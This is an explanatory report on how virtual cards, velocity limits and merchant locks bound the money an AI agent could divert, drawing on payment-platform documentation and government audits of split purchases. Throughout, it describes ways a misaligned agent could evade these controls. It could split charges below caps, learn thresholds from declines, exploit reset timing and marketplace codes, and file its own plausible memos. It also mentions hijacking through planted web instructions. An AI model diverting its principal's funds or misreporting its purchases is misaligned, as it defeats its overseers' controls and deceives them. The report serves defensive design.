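# Virtual cards and per-agent budgets as limits on the resources an AI agent can divert

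## What are virtual cards and agent budgets?

A virtual card is a payment card number that a bank or card program issues without plastic. It has an expiry date and security code, and online shops accept it as they would an ordinary card. A company can restrict it more narrowly than an ordinary card, to one purchase, one shop or one user, and can cancel it without affecting anyone else's card. During 2025 and 2026, several payment companies began selling virtual cards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as booking flights or buying software without a person taking each step.

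An agent budget is the amount an agent may spend in a stated period, enforced by cards, software or both. The agent spends with delegated authority, meaning that its principal, the person or company it acts for, lets it pay within limits without reviewing every purchase. The budget limits the loss if some of those purchases are bad. Mercury, an American financial technology company, promises in its help page *Agent cards* that its controls "cap your maximum exposure" at the limits on the cards a customer hands over. This is reassuring if the agent only makes mistakes. A misaligned agent, one that pursues ends its principal did not intend and would not accept, is a harder case, and judging it requires some knowledge of how card payments work.

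### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a company asks an agent to subscribe to a $40-a-month design tool. If the agent pays with a Mercury card, it fetches the card's number, expiry date and security code through an API and enters them in the vendor's checkout form. Mercury warns that the safety of those details then depends on the agent and the AI provider that runs it.

The $40 payment involves five parties. The company is the cardholder. The issuer is the bank or program that provides the card and approves or declines its charges. The design tool's vendor is the merchant, and the acquirer is the bank or processor that handles the vendor's card payments. A network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the acquirer and the issuer. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024) divides this process into three phases.

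The first step is authorization, which happens while the agent waits at the checkout. The vendor's checkout passes the card details and the amount to the acquirer, usually through a processor. The acquirer sends a request over the network to the issuer, which checks the account for sufficient funds and signs of fraud, then approves or declines the payment.

During clearing, the merchant's side submits the final amount, and the issuer posts it to the company's account. That amount can differ from the authorized one, as when a restaurant customer adds a tip, so a limit that the issuer checks at authorization does not always limit what the company pays. In settlement, the issuer sends the money to the acquirer. Clearing and settlement together usually take one to three business days. Merchants typically pay 1% to 3% of each sale in fees, which the banks, the network and the processors share,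 so the vendor gives up between 40 cents and $1.20 of the $40.

The vendor knows what it sold, but the card issuer knows much less. *Issuing for agents*, developer documentation from the large payments company Stripe, includes a sample authorization request. The request lists the amount, the merchant's name, category, city and country, and any labels the company attached to the card beforehand, such as an order number or the agent's identifier, but it has no field for the goods. The company can run its own check on each request, and by default it has two seconds to reply before Stripe applies the card's standing rules. But a $40 charge from the design vendor looks the same in the request whether the agent bought the plan its principal wanted or something else the vendor sells for $40. To learn which, the company has to look at the receipt, which the agent often files itself.

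A month later the vendor charges the card again, this time without an agent at the checkout. Mercury lists software subscriptions among the uses of its agent cards. *Agent Cards*, the documentation for Ramp's competing product, lists recurring charges as a planned feature, so a Ramp agent card would cover the first $40 charge but not the renewals.

A merchant can also refund all or part of a payment to the card account. In a chargeback, the cardholder instead disputes the charge with the issuer. If the issuer agrees, it recovers the money from the acquirer, which then collects it from the merchant.

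The $40 comes from a balance the company has loaded in advance if the card is prepaid, while the issuer of a postpaid card advances the money and bills the company later. Debit cards, which Mercury also offers to agents, draw directly on a bank account.

### The controls on a card

The single-use card is the strictest common control. GSA SmartPay, the US government's payment card program, describes issuing a separate virtual card number for each payment and setting its limit to the payment amount, so the merchant cannot charge more than the agency approved. A merchant lock restricts a card to one seller but may still allow many purchases there.

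Category controls are coarser. Visa defines a merchant category code (MCC) as a four-digit number for the type of goods or services a merchant provides, so it describes the seller rather than the item bought. An issuer can allow or block whole codes. Stripe gives the example of a travel agent's card that works only at airlines and hotels. Ramp blocks thirteen categories for agent purchases, including betting, securities dealers and "quasi cash", which covers things easily converted into money.

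A velocity limit caps the number or total value of charges within a period, and companies often pair it with a maximum for each charge. One of Stripe's examples allows $1,000 a month and $100 per charge. These are hard caps, which block further spending instead of only sending an alert. The monthly limit renews, so if a card has a limit of *L* per month and total funding of *F*, its nominal ceiling over *n* months is the smaller of *nL* and *F*. With enough funding, the $1,000 card permits $12,000 in a year. Fireblocks, a company that provides wallets for digital assets, similarly defines an agent's effective budget as its wallet's funding combined with a cap per period, and advises customers to set both deliberately in case they misjudge one.

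A spend-management platform is software that issues company cards, sets their limits, routes approvals and matches receipts. Customers of Ramp, one such platform, set up "funds", which are pots of money with their own limits and merchant rules. Ramp's agent cards draw on these funds.

None of these controls fully captures what a company means when it gives permission to buy. *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier, after which its agent finds a cheaper quote elsewhere. Buying from the new supplier would stay under the spending limit, but the company didn't approve that purchase.

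### What companies offer agents in late 2026

PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (early November 2026) lists Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate as providers of corporate cards for agents. These cards differ considerably in design.

Mercury launched a standing card for agents in August 2026. A person creates the card in the web or mobile app and sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit. The agent can read the card's details, but it cannot create another agent card, raise the limit or unfreeze the card. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* reported at the launch that the company using the card also controls which merchants and categories are eligible. On its help page, however, Mercury lists only limits on amounts and promises finer controls in the future, so a buyer may want to check which description is current.

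Ramp issues a new card number for every purchase, valid at one merchant and capped at the amount the agent requested. The number expires after the first authorization or after 12 hours. This limits any single charge far more tightly than a monthly allowance would, but the agent can request another number, so the limit on total spending comes from the funds behind the cards. According to Ramp's *Payments*, the agent has no separate identity and uses the funds and permissions of the employee who connected it. Its budget is therefore the total that employee could spend across all the funds they can use, unless the company restricts it further. Ramp is also testing purchases through x402, a protocol that lets software pay over the web. These purchases draw on a separate wallet, to which card and fund controls do not necessarily apply.

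Stripe sells the parts that other companies use to build such products. Its *Giving agents the ability to pay*, from April 2026, describes card-issuing tools for agents and Link, a ready-made wallet that runs on them. Lithic, which also supplies card technology to developers, makes a similar offer in *Unlock agentic commerce*.

Some providers let agents create their own cards. The Paypers, a payments news site, describes Corpay's Agent Card as a way for agents to generate virtual cards under a company's controls. Meow's *Corporate Cards for AI Agents* (2026) covers cards issued by people and cards issued by agents, although Meow sets the default amount an agent can move at zero dollars (*Spend Controls for AI Agents*). Anthropic's *Privacy.com*, the listing for that virtual card service in Claude's connector directory, includes tools for creating a card and changing its spending limit. Interlace's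 *Agent Card Overview* describes a stricter arrangement, in which each card has a lifetime limit of $20. The phrase "the agent has its own virtual card" could therefore mean a card with a $20 lifetime limit or one whose limit the agent can change.

Few figures on use have been published, and they count all of a platform's customers, not just those who have given a card to an agent. PYMNTS reports that Mercury has more than 300,000 entrepreneurs as customers, and the research firm Sacra reports that Ramp had more than 85,000 businesses in October 2026, up from 50,000 at the start of the year. Finance chiefs seem more willing to take an AI's advice than to let it move money. In a survey that PYMNTS published, 52% were open to autonomous AI that advises them on liquidity or on when to pay bills, while less than a third would let it move money between budgets.

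### Error, hijacking and misalignment

An agent can waste its principal's money because it makes a mistake, because an outsider has hijacked it, or because it is misaligned. Suppose a company asks an agent to buy a $40 subscription to a design tool. An agent that makes a mistake buys the annual plan when the company wanted the monthly one. A hijacked agent follows instructions that someone planted on a web page and pays that person's shop instead. A misaligned agent buys something for its own ends and records the purchase as a design tool. This last case is diversion, the use of delegated money or resources for ends other than the principal's.

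A hard cap works the same way in all three cases, because the issuer can decline a charge without knowing why the agent attempted it. Mercury's help page accordingly covers a "compromised or out-of-control agent" in one phrase. Below the cap, the cause matters. If an honest but clumsy agent with a $1,000 monthly card botches one purchase in fifty, the expected waste is about $20. A misaligned agent can choose its bad purchases from everything the rules permit, so the designer of the controls needs to plan for the maximum loss rather than the average, and that could be the full $1,000.

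Hijacking falls somewhere in between. The attacker may be just as purposeful, but has to work through an agent someone else set up and move the value out of the company to somewhere they can reach. A fraud system can look for signs of this, such as a new payee or an odd delivery address.

Card systems have been built over decades to stop thieves and overspenders. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Merchant Processing* (2014) describes authorization as a way to block stolen and fraudulent cards, and cardholders who are over their limits or behind on their accounts. Online payments also test whether the buyer is human, authorized and in control, as PYMNTS's *Lithic Says Everything Payments Assumes About Shopping Is About to Break* summarizes it. A misaligned agent fails only the "human" part, which the company using it has deliberately waived. The company also gave the agent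 valid credentials. The agent may know the spending rules from its instructions or the platform's public documentation, and can keep its purchases within them.

An agent can also write its own justification for a purchase. On Ramp, the agent that makes a purchase also completes the receipt, the memo and the accounting code. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* requires a "context" with each spending request in the Link wallet. This gives a reviewer something to read, but it is only as reliable as the agent that wrote it. For the same reason, a fall in policy violations is weak evidence that agents are not diverting money. PYMNTS cites Ramp's own data, in which out-of-policy spending events fell 62% over two years at companies that use agents to manage expenses. That is useful against careless spending, but the count would not include a purchase that breaks no written rule and comes with a plausible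 memo.

The closer human parallel is an employee who misuses a company card. Under Mercury's terms, the customer is responsible for an agent's purchases as it would be for an employee's, and only theft of the card details by a "genuine outside party" goes through the fraud process. Ordinary dispute rights remain, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency lists four grounds for chargebacks: technical faults, clerical mistakes, undelivered goods and unauthorized use. None of them fits well if the vendor delivered what the agent ordered at the agreed price. Card networks have begun to ask for better evidence of what the user wanted. Visa requires registered providers of agent payments to verify the user's instruction, according to the law firm Goodwin's note *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026).

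Most of the protection therefore comes from the budget. In *Vault API*, Mercury's release note for developers, Mason gives the goal as "ringfencing your total exposure" to the cards the customer has handed over. With a budget of *B*, the promise is that the company loses no more than *B* through those cards. That promise fails if charges can exceed their limits or if the agent can get more cards. The value the agent obtains can differ from the company's loss. It could be well below *B*, since the agent has to buy from real merchants and may find little there that serves its purposes. It could also be above *B*, if the agent can run up bills that aren't charged to the card or get things of value without paying. The question for the rest of this report is whether a budget of a given size caps what a misaligned agent can obtain and, if not, how far the two can differ.

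## How well do amount and velocity limits hold?

To enforce a spending limit, the issuer adds each new charge to what the card has already spent in the period and declines the charge if the sum is over the limit. How much an agent can spend depends on when the period starts, which cards share the running total, how quickly the issuer updates that total and how it treats refunds. Issuing platforms, the companies whose software runs card programs, differ on all of these. A company that knows only the dollar limit can misjudge its exposure by a factor of two, or of ten if its agent holds five cards.

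### How issuers count spending

A per-charge limit needs no running total, because the issuer checks only the current charge. Daily, weekly and monthly limits reset when the period ends, while a lifetime limit never resets. Marqeta's *Velocity Controls* covers all of these limits, plus a cap on the number of charges, for customers of its issuing platform. If several limits apply to the same user, a charge must pass all of them.

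Platforms measure limit periods differently. Under Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, every date-based period begins at midnight UTC, which is 7 p.m. in New York in winter. However, Stripe's guide for agents describes the same limits as running over a "rolling period", so a company that cares about the difference should test it. Lithic's older limits are rolling. According to its *Spend Limits*, a daily limit looks back 24 hours from each authorization and a monthly limit looks back about 25 days, so an agent could spend about $15,000 a year on a card with a $1,000 monthly limit, rather than $12,000. Lithic's newer system, described in *Velocity Limit Rules*, offers both calendar periods that begin at midnight Eastern time and rolling windows of ten seconds to about 31 days.

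Default limits protect companies that forget to set their own. Stripe limits a new card with no limits of its own to $500 a day, which still allows $182,500 over a year, and separately caps each authorization at $10,000. Lithic's accounts start with limits of $1,250 a day and $5,000 a month. Mastercard's *Card Controls* describes a commercial product that requires at least one limit on each virtual card.

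A company can easily remove a backstop by accident. Stripe's $500 default applies only if the company sets no spending limits, so a company that sets only a $100 cap per charge appears to have no cap on the total. A Stripe limit on one merchant category doesn't restrict spending in the others. On Lithic, a card limit of zero means no limit under the older system, but a zero in a newer velocity rule blocks every charge the rule covers. Marqeta leaves a new velocity control inactive until someone switches it on. An honest agent might not run into one of these gaps for years, but a misaligned agent with access to the card's settings could find them by reading those settings.

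The running total also lags. Stripe adds up spending on a "best-effort basis" and warns of a delay of up to 30 seconds. Lithic calls its total "eventually consistent", meaning it catches up after a while, and says that a card may exceed its limit in edge cases. Lithic gives no figure for the delay. The possible excess is the number of charges the issuer approves before the total catches up, multiplied by the maximum charge. With a $100 cap per charge, ten extra approvals could add $1,000. Software can make ten purchases in half a minute, which people seldom do, although merchants' checkout pages would slow it down.

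A company can close most of this gap by tracking spending itself. When Stripe asks it to check an authorization request, the company can reserve the money in its own ledger before answering, so that two simultaneous requests can't both draw on the same remaining $100. Lithic built its limits to control the rate of spending rather than to keep accounts, so it refers customers who need exact figures to a separate balance product.

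Limits also differ in how they treat refunds. On Lithic, a refund restores a lifetime allowance once it clears, but not a daily, monthly or annual one. If an agent spends $900 on a card with a $1,000 monthly limit and gets the $900 back, a second $900 purchase that month will be declined. Marqeta's *Controlling Spending* describes a system that restores the amount but not the number of charges. If a user with limits of $100 and three charges a day spends $100 and gets $50 back, the user can spend another $50 that day, in up to two charges. Purchases then total $150 against a $100 limit, although the company has paid only $100 net. Lithic's periodic limits are stricter, but an honest agent that returns a faulty product may have to wait weeks to buy a replacement.

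### Midnight, and more than one card

Suppose an agent has a card with a $2,000 daily limit that resets at midnight. It spends $2,000 at 11:58 p.m. and another $2,000 at 12:02 a.m. Both charges are within the limit, but the company has lost $4,000 in four minutes. Under a rolling 24-hour limit, the issuer would decline the second charge and any others until 24 hours after the first.

The table extends the example to five cards and a longer period. It assumes that the account holds enough money and that the running total is always up to date.

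| Arrangement | Most the agent can spend in four minutes around midnight | Most it can spend in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One card, $2,000 a day, midnight reset | $4,000 | $60,000 |
| One card, $2,000 in any 24 hours | $2,000 | $60,000 |
| Five cards, each $2,000 a day, midnight reset | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Five cards sharing $2,000 a day, midnight reset | $4,000 | $60,000 |
| Five cards sharing $2,000 in any 24 hours | $2,000 | $60,000 |
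| The same, plus a shared lifetime limit of $10,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |

Compared with a limit that resets at midnight, a rolling 24-hour window halves the most an agent can spend within a few minutes, but it doesn't reduce the most it can spend in a month. It is most useful against a sudden burst of spending, when the company needs time to notice and freeze the card. If a platform only offers midnight resets, a company that wants to lose no more than $2,000 in any 24 hours can set the daily limit to $1,000, because any 24-hour period spans at most two calendar days. This also limits an honest agent to $1,000 a day.

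Sharing one limit across the cards saves much more. A Stripe limit can apply to a single card or to all of a cardholder's cards. Stripe also carries a card's spending over to its replacement, so an agent doesn't get a fresh allowance by reporting a card lost. Lithic lets a company choose whether a rule counts each card separately or the whole account. Wise, a payments company that also issues cards, has limits for individual cards and limits for a customer profile, which all the profile's cards share, according to Wise's *Spend Limits*.

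Marqeta doesn't let customers attach a control to a single card. A limit on a user always covers every card that user holds, so an agent can't multiply its allowance by collecting cards. But each user has a separate allowance, even when several users share a parent account. If a company registers five agents as five users with $2,000 a day each, its exposure is $10,000 a day. Separate limits would be reasonable for five unrelated employees, who are unlikely to all misuse their cards in the same week. But five agents that run on the same AI model may well share the same fault, so the company also needs a limit on their combined spending.

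Mercury sets limits card by card, so the total that agents can spend depends as much on how many cards they have as on the limit on each one. The number of cards depends on who is authorized to create them, which a later section covers.

### Split purchases on government cards

The US government has decades of experience with employees who hold valid cards and have a reason to stay under a limit. Its purchase cards let employees buy supplies directly from vendors, and they don't need competing quotes for purchases below a set amount, called the micropurchase threshold. An employee who wants to avoid getting quotes for a larger order can divide it into several smaller charges. Auditors call this a split purchase, and federal procurement rules prohibit it.

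The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reported such cases since the early 2000s. GAO's *Navy Purchase Card Controls* described same-day purchases from the same vendor that appeared to get around cardholders' single-purchase limits and the threshold, then $2,500. In GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008), an Agriculture Department employee bought a Toyota Land Cruiser with convenience checks, which are paper checks drawn on a purchase card account. Each check had a printed limit of $25,000, and the employee wrote two for that amount and a third for $7,811. The car went to the overseas office that had asked for it, so nothing appears to have been diverted, but the limit would not have stopped a theft either.

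It is hard to establish how often cardholders split purchases. The 2008 audit took a statistical sample of one year's purchase card transactions over $50, which totaled almost $14 billion. It estimated that 41% lacked proper authorization or evidence that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods. In a second sample, of purchases above $2,500, the figure was 48%. These rates measure missing safeguards and do not directly show how often purchases were split.

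GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) found fewer problems. GAO took a random sample of 300 from more than 17 million micropurchases made in fiscal year 2014, with 100 each from the Department of Defense, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and all other agencies. It estimated that 22% had incomplete approval records and 2% were improper. One of the 300 was a split purchase. GAO also examined seven suspected splits and confirmed none. The result is reassuring about ordinary staff, but a sample of single transactions isn't well suited to finding splits, because the evidence is in the neighboring charges.

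Searches of whole data sets give much larger numbers. The VA inspector general's *FY 2017 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2018) flagged potential splits amounting to 12.4% of purchase card activity. In another search, the same office found about 226,000 potential splits worth more than $560 million, or about $2,500 each, according to an item in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. For scale, the department's purchase cards carried $5.5 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to the inspector general's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024), which rated the risk as medium.

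Most of the gap between 12.4% and one in 300 probably exists because the higher figure counts potential splits. A search can find charges that look like parts of one purchase, but someone has to decide whether they are. Even auditors can seem to decide similar cases differently. Two of the seven suspected splits that GAO cleared were same-day payments to one company for maintenance of military housing, and GAO accepted them as separate purchases because the work was on different units. At one VA health system, VA OIG treated repeated purchases of the same construction work as splits even though the jobs were in different rooms or buildings. Staff there had believed this was allowed because the accounting department had told them so in training. The two cases may differ in ways that justify the different answers, but an issuer that sees only a merchant, a date and an amount couldn't tell whether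 either one involved a split purchase.

Several people can also split a purchase between them. A review of pandemic spending at the Department of the Interior, covered in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, found that cardholders appeared to split purchases alone or with colleagues in their units. Five agents with separate budgets could do the same. A search that groups charges by card number would miss a split across several cards, but one that groups them by vendor and date across the whole organization could find it.

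Reviewers can miss violations even in transactions that software has flagged. The Defense Department's inspector general examined 112 Army transactions that an automated system had marked as high-risk. It found 17 that broke the rules, worth $1.2 million, and the Army had caught only one of them. The sample wasn't random and wasn't limited to split purchases, so the figures don't give a general detection rate. They do suggest that alerts do little good unless someone has time to follow them up.

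Economists look for a related pattern called bunching, an excess of purchases priced just below a threshold. Detecting it doesn't require proving what any one buyer intended. A company could plot its agents' charges and look for a cluster just under the amount at which a person has to approve them. Some bunching is innocent, since vendors often charge $99 and an agent that knows it has $100 to spend may sensibly choose the plan that fits. A better test is to move the threshold without telling the agent and see whether the cluster moves too. If it does, the agent has probably been learning the threshold by observing which purchases go through.

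Some of the worst cases in the audits involved small payments that continued for a long time, without any splitting. A Forest Service employee embezzled $642,000 over six years by writing about 180 convenience checks to a partner, and the agency found out only from a whistleblower (GAO reported the case in 2008). The checks averaged roughly $8,900 a month, so a monthly limit of $9,000 would have let them all through if they had been spread evenly. A postmaster charged about $1,100 in dating subscriptions to a government card over 15 months. They were the only charges on the card, and the Postal Service approved and paid every one.

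### What a per-charge cap does to an agent

A per-charge cap slows an agent much less than it slows an employee. An employee who splits an order to stay under the cap spends time on each extra charge and leaves another record that a colleague might notice, whereas an agent can make a tenth charge with hardly any more effort than the first. A company therefore shouldn't count on the cap to limit total spending.

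The cap is still useful when the product can't be divided. An agent with a cap of $100 can't buy a $5,000 server unless the vendor accepts several smaller payments. But much of what companies want agents to buy is sold in small amounts. Mercury lists online advertising and API usage (metered access to other companies' software) among the uses of its agent cards, and a buyer can often get these a few dollars at a time.

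Only some of the employees' motives would apply to an agent. Many of the VA's staff split purchases to avoid paperwork or because they had misunderstood the rule. An agent has no reason to find paperwork boring, but it may have been trained to finish tasks, and waiting for approval delays them. It could therefore split an order to avoid the approval step, as some of the staff did, without wanting anything its principal would object to. This makes splitting a weak sign of misalignment, but still a good reason to check what the agent bought.

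### Card testing

Card issuers and networks can detect patterns of outside fraud that a single merchant might miss. In card testing, someone with a list of stolen or guessed card numbers tries small payments to find out which work. If the tester spreads the attempts over many shops, each shop sees a few small orders, some of which fail, and has little reason for alarm. The issuer sees attempts on all of its cards, and the network sees attempts across issuers, so both can notice the burst. Stripe offers companies that issue cards through it a risk score for each authorization that includes signs of card testing. Visa also monitors acquirers for unusual volumes of such attempts.

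An agent with a valid card doesn't need to test whether it works. Its charges include the correct security code and billing address, which Stripe suggests treating as signs in favor of approval. A detector built to find stolen card numbers would therefore have little evidence for flagging the agent's charges.

An issuer can see that an agent has bought the same service from three competitors on the same day, which no single vendor can see. If the company gives the agent cards from two issuers, neither issuer sees the agent's total spending, and the company has to add it up from its own records.

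Failed attempts are also worth counting, because an agent that doesn't know its limit could learn it from which charges the issuer declines. Ordinary velocity limits tend not to count them. On Marqeta, declined charges and requests that only check whether an account exists don't count toward a limit by default, although a customer can set up a control that counts declined charges instead. Stripe suggests that companies flag an agent that has attempted an unusual number of transactions in a short time. Failed attempts are a weaker signal for an agent that already knows its limit, because it can stay below the limit without being declined.

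### Totals that only a person can reset

Daily and monthly limits refill whether or not anyone has looked at the spending, and neither rolling windows nor shared totals fix this. European payment rules handle a similar problem with a cumulative counter. The European Union's standards on customer authentication, published in 2018, let a payer skip the usual identity check for an online payment of up to €30. The payment provider must count all such payments since the last check, however long ago it was, and require a new check after they pass €100 in total or five in a row, depending on which count the provider uses.

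A company could do the same with an agent by replacing a limit of $1,000 a month with a total of $1,000 that refills only after a person has reviewed the purchases. If nobody looks for a year, the agent could spend $12,000 under the monthly limit but only $1,000 under the counter. An honest agent that needs $300 a month would require a review about every three months. The counter doesn't help if the reviewer approves everything unread.

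Most issuing platforms already support this through lifetime limits, which a person can raise after each review. But Marqeta counts only charges made after the lifetime control is created, so replacing the control resets the count. Lithic restores room under a lifetime limit when refunds clear. Mercury's agent cards have no lifetime limit, so customers would have to freeze the card or lower its spending limit themselves.

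The limit also has to be close to what the agent needs to spend. GAO's *VHA Purchase Cards* (2004) found that the VA's health service had no procedure for basing cardholders' credit limits on what they spent. An agent that needs $300 a month and has a monthly limit of $1,000 can divert $700 without delaying its work, and so without giving anyone a reason to ask where the money went. With a limit of $350, it could divert only $50 before its work ran short of money.

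## Does a merchant-category lock control what an agent buys?

An agent with a tight spending limit can still buy the wrong things. A category lock, which approves or declines charges based on the seller's merchant category code, can block charges from casinos and jewelers. But it doesn't control what the agent buys from a permitted seller, or for whom.

### Who assigns the code

The international standard ISO 18245, *Retail financial services* (2023), defines the codes but doesn't require anyone to use them. The card networks impose that requirement. Visa's *Merchant Data Standards Manual* (2025) makes acquirers responsible for giving each merchant the correct code and allows Visa to demand corrections. However, *Merchants Category Codes*, from the large payment processor Fiserv, notes that each acquirer can categorize merchants differently, and Citi's *Merchant Category Codes* adds that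 some networks don't recognize every code. A merchant that changes its acquirer could therefore fall outside a company's lock without changing what it sells.

A merchant category code normally reflects the line of business with the highest annual sales. One of Visa's examples is a shop that sells books, stationery, newspapers and CDs. Books bring in the most money, so the shop uses the bookstore code, even when a customer buys only a CD. The Green Sheet, a payments trade publication, gives the harder case of a business that sells Christmas trees in December and fireworks in July.

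Some codes describe how a merchant sells rather than what it sells. A company that sells through catalogs, mailings or telemarketing must use a direct-marketing code, whether its products are physical or digital. If it sells software this way, a lock that allows only software codes will decline the purchase.

Visa is stricter about sales that issuers often want to block. An online merchant that takes bets must use a gambling code for all its transactions, even if gambling is a sideline. Cryptocurrency sales need their own category code, and the authorization request must carry markers that identify the purchase as cryptocurrency and quasi-cash. These markers give the issuer information about the item as well as about the seller, which is rare.

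The issuer receives the merchant's category code in time to approve or decline the purchase. US federal regulations against illegal internet gambling let card companies comply by using a system of codes that must accompany each authorization request. Marqeta passes the code on to the companies that issue cards through it. Those companies have to keep their lists of allowed or blocked codes current, since Visa scheduled changes for April 2026 to support new codes. When a merchant moves to a new code, a lock that allows only listed codes will start declining its charges, while a lock that blocks listed codes may start letting them through.

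### Small merchants behind a payment facilitator

A payment facilitator is a company that signs up merchants on an acquirer's behalf, collects their card payments, or both. Many small sellers take cards this way and have no direct contract with the acquirer. Under the rules in Visa's *Beyond the Acquirer* (2024), the acquirer must join the contract once a merchant's annual Visa sales pass $1 million. Below that, the accuracy of the merchant's category code depends largely on the facilitator.

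Visa requires the facilitator to evaluate every merchant it signs and assign the code that best fits the merchant's business. If the facilitator does this well, a category lock works as well at a two-person software company as at a large one. But many facilitators approve merchants automatically, and Visa's *Payment Facilitator and Marketplace Risk Guide* (2021) warns that poorly managed automatic approval makes it easier for fraudulent applicants to be accepted. The acquirer remains responsible for what the facilitator and its merchants do, so it has a reason to check them.

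That safeguard is weaker if the intermediary is part of the fraud. Allied Wallet, a payment processor, connected online merchants with acquirers. In the Department of Justice's *Two Plead Guilty to Bank Fraud Conspiracy Targeting Payment Card Industry* (2024), the company's former chief operating officer and its former vice president of operations admitted conspiring to deceive banks about more than $150 million in card payments to prohibited or high-risk businesses, including online gaming. The payments went through more than 100 sham merchant accounts. According to the charging documents, the conspirators used shell companies, fake websites for household goods and false category codes. A block on gambling codes would not have stopped a payment coded as home goods.

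The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also pursued processors over the merchants they accept. In September 2026, Humboldt Merchant Services agreed to pay $12 million and stop processing payments for merchants with a higher risk of fraud. Law360's *Humboldt To Pay FTC $12M Over 'Sham' Merchant Payment Biz* reports that the FTC accused it of serving more than 1,000 merchants that defrauded customers. PYMNTS's *Nuvei Case Turns Chargebacks Into an FTC Warning Sign* (2026) describes two FTC cases as making it more important for processors to know about merchants before approving them. A processor that doesn't know what its merchants do could miss a wrong category code as well as fraud, though the two are different problems.

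### Marketplaces

A marketplace brings many sellers together on one website and takes the payments itself, so card networks treat the marketplace as the merchant. If it has a single line of business, such as food delivery, it uses the merchant category code for that business. Otherwise it can use 5262, a code for marketplaces in general, which Visa compares to a department store.

The issuer may learn very little about who made the sale. Visa lets the marketplace give only its own name in the payment data. *Visa Marketplace Mandate*, American Express' guide for users of its payment gateway, instructs marketplaces not to send details of individual sellers, apart from their location. *Visa requirements for foreign-retailer marketplace transactions*, a support page from the payment processor Checkout.com, says that since October 2025 a marketplace can also report a foreign seller's country and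 share of the payment, but none of these details identify the goods.

Suppose a company lets its agent buy keyboards and cables on a marketplace. The agent could add a phone from another seller to the same basket, and the issuer would see one charge from the marketplace. Blocking the marketplace's category code, 5262, would prevent this, but the agent then couldn't buy keyboards there either.

Visa bars travel agents and sellers in certain high-risk categories from selling through a marketplace, and no foreign seller may exceed both $10 million and 10% of the marketplace's annual Visa sales. These limits do little to narrow the range of ordinary goods an agent can buy there. An agent can also use this gap more easily than a false code, because the gap exists even when the marketplace, the acquirer and the seller all follow the rules.

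### Merchants with the wrong code

A merchant's category code can become wrong without any fraud. Visa gives the example of a beauty salon whose spa begins to earn more than its hairdressing. The business must then change its code or process spa sales separately under a second one. Visa strongly recommends that acquirers review codes periodically, but a code can stay out of date until someone does.

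Fraud has produced much larger errors. The Department of Justice described a case in which defendants disguised more than $150 million in marijuana sales as purchases from phony online merchants, with names such as happypuppybox.com and incorrect category codes. The Philippine central bank found a similar problem with gambling, and *BSP Plans Merchant Screening Rules After Online Casino Probe* (Davidovic, 2026) reports that more than 8,000 merchant accounts were linked to suspected illegal online casinos. Those payments may not have been made by card, but they show that a merchant's registered business can misrepresent what it sells.

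Payment patterns can look odd even when the registered business looks normal. Tupikova (2026), in *Philippine Central Bank Finds 8,000 Salons and Bakeries Were Casino Fronts*, describes thousands of 50-peso bets, each worth about a dollar, that appeared after midnight as payments to beauty parlors and corner shops. The Green Sheet suggests comparing the category code with the size and time of the payment, so a one-dollar payment to a hair salon at 2 a.m. would look suspicious. Time of day is less useful for judging an agent's online purchases, since an agent can work all night.

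Visa runs a compliance program to find illegal sales and miscoded merchants, and can penalize acquirers that break the rules. Many acquirers and facilitators also hire firms to monitor merchants' websites and transactions.

These cases don't show how often category codes are wrong, because investigators started with suspicious merchants. A company can estimate the error rate for its own suppliers by drawing a random sample of past charges and comparing each code with the merchant's actual business. If it finds no errors in 200 charges, the true rate is probably below about 1.5%, at a 95% confidence level. It should separately count charges where the code was right but the agent bought something unexpected, since more accurate codes wouldn't prevent those.

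False merchant codes may help a misaligned agent less than the criminal cases suggest. In those cases, merchants and processors arranged the false codes to get payments past issuers. An agent would have to find or control such a merchant, which a later section covers. Visa also has more reason to investigate a casino coded as a salon than a web host coded as a consulting firm, so a lock that blocks gambling probably relies on better-policed codes than one that allows only software.

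### Locks to a named merchant

A merchant lock is stricter than a category lock. If a company allows its agent to pay only one software vendor, the agent can't switch to another vendor with the same category code.

The issuer still has to recognize the merchant. Visa provides only 25 characters for the name and lets merchants add an order number after it. When a free trial ends, the merchant can add words such as "End Trial" to the first paid charge. A lock that requires an exact match on the name could decline that charge, even though the company approved the subscription. A looser match could accept every merchant that uses the same payment facilitator if the facilitator's name comes first. Matching the ID number that the acquirer gives the merchant avoids both problems, but may fail if the merchant changes its acquirer.

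A merchant lock restricts an agent only if a person or a separate system approves the list of merchants. Ramp's agent cards work at one merchant each, but the agent can request another card for its next purchase. If the agent also chooses the merchant, the lock protects the company against a thief who steals the card number but does little to restrict the agent.

The drawback of a merchant lock is that the agent can't use a new supplier without asking. PYMNTS gives the example of an agent that finds a cheaper quote from another supplier. The lock would stop that purchase even if the company wanted the saving. Before turning on the lock, a company can use its records to estimate how many legitimate purchases it would block. Suppose its agent made 400 legitimate purchases last year, 360 from ten regular vendors and 40 from vendors it used only once. A lock to the ten regular vendors would have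 declined 10% of the purchases. For a category lock, the company can run the same test with the merchant-category codes on its past charges.

### Checking the items

Cards for US health spending accounts show how a payment system can check individual goods. Employees use these accounts to pay medical costs with untaxed money. A pharmacy may sell bandages and candy under the same category code, so the card issuer can't tell from the code alone whether a purchase qualifies. Under a system that the Internal Revenue Service approved in 2006, the store's checkout software compares each item with a list of eligible medical goods. The card pays for the eligible items, and the customer pays for the candy another way.

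The system requires the store to maintain the list and run the software. A supermarket without the system generally can't accept the card even for bandages, although stores that sell almost entirely medical goods can qualify for an exception. For company agents, software vendors would have to agree on product descriptions and send them with each authorization request, so an issuer couldn't add this check on its own.

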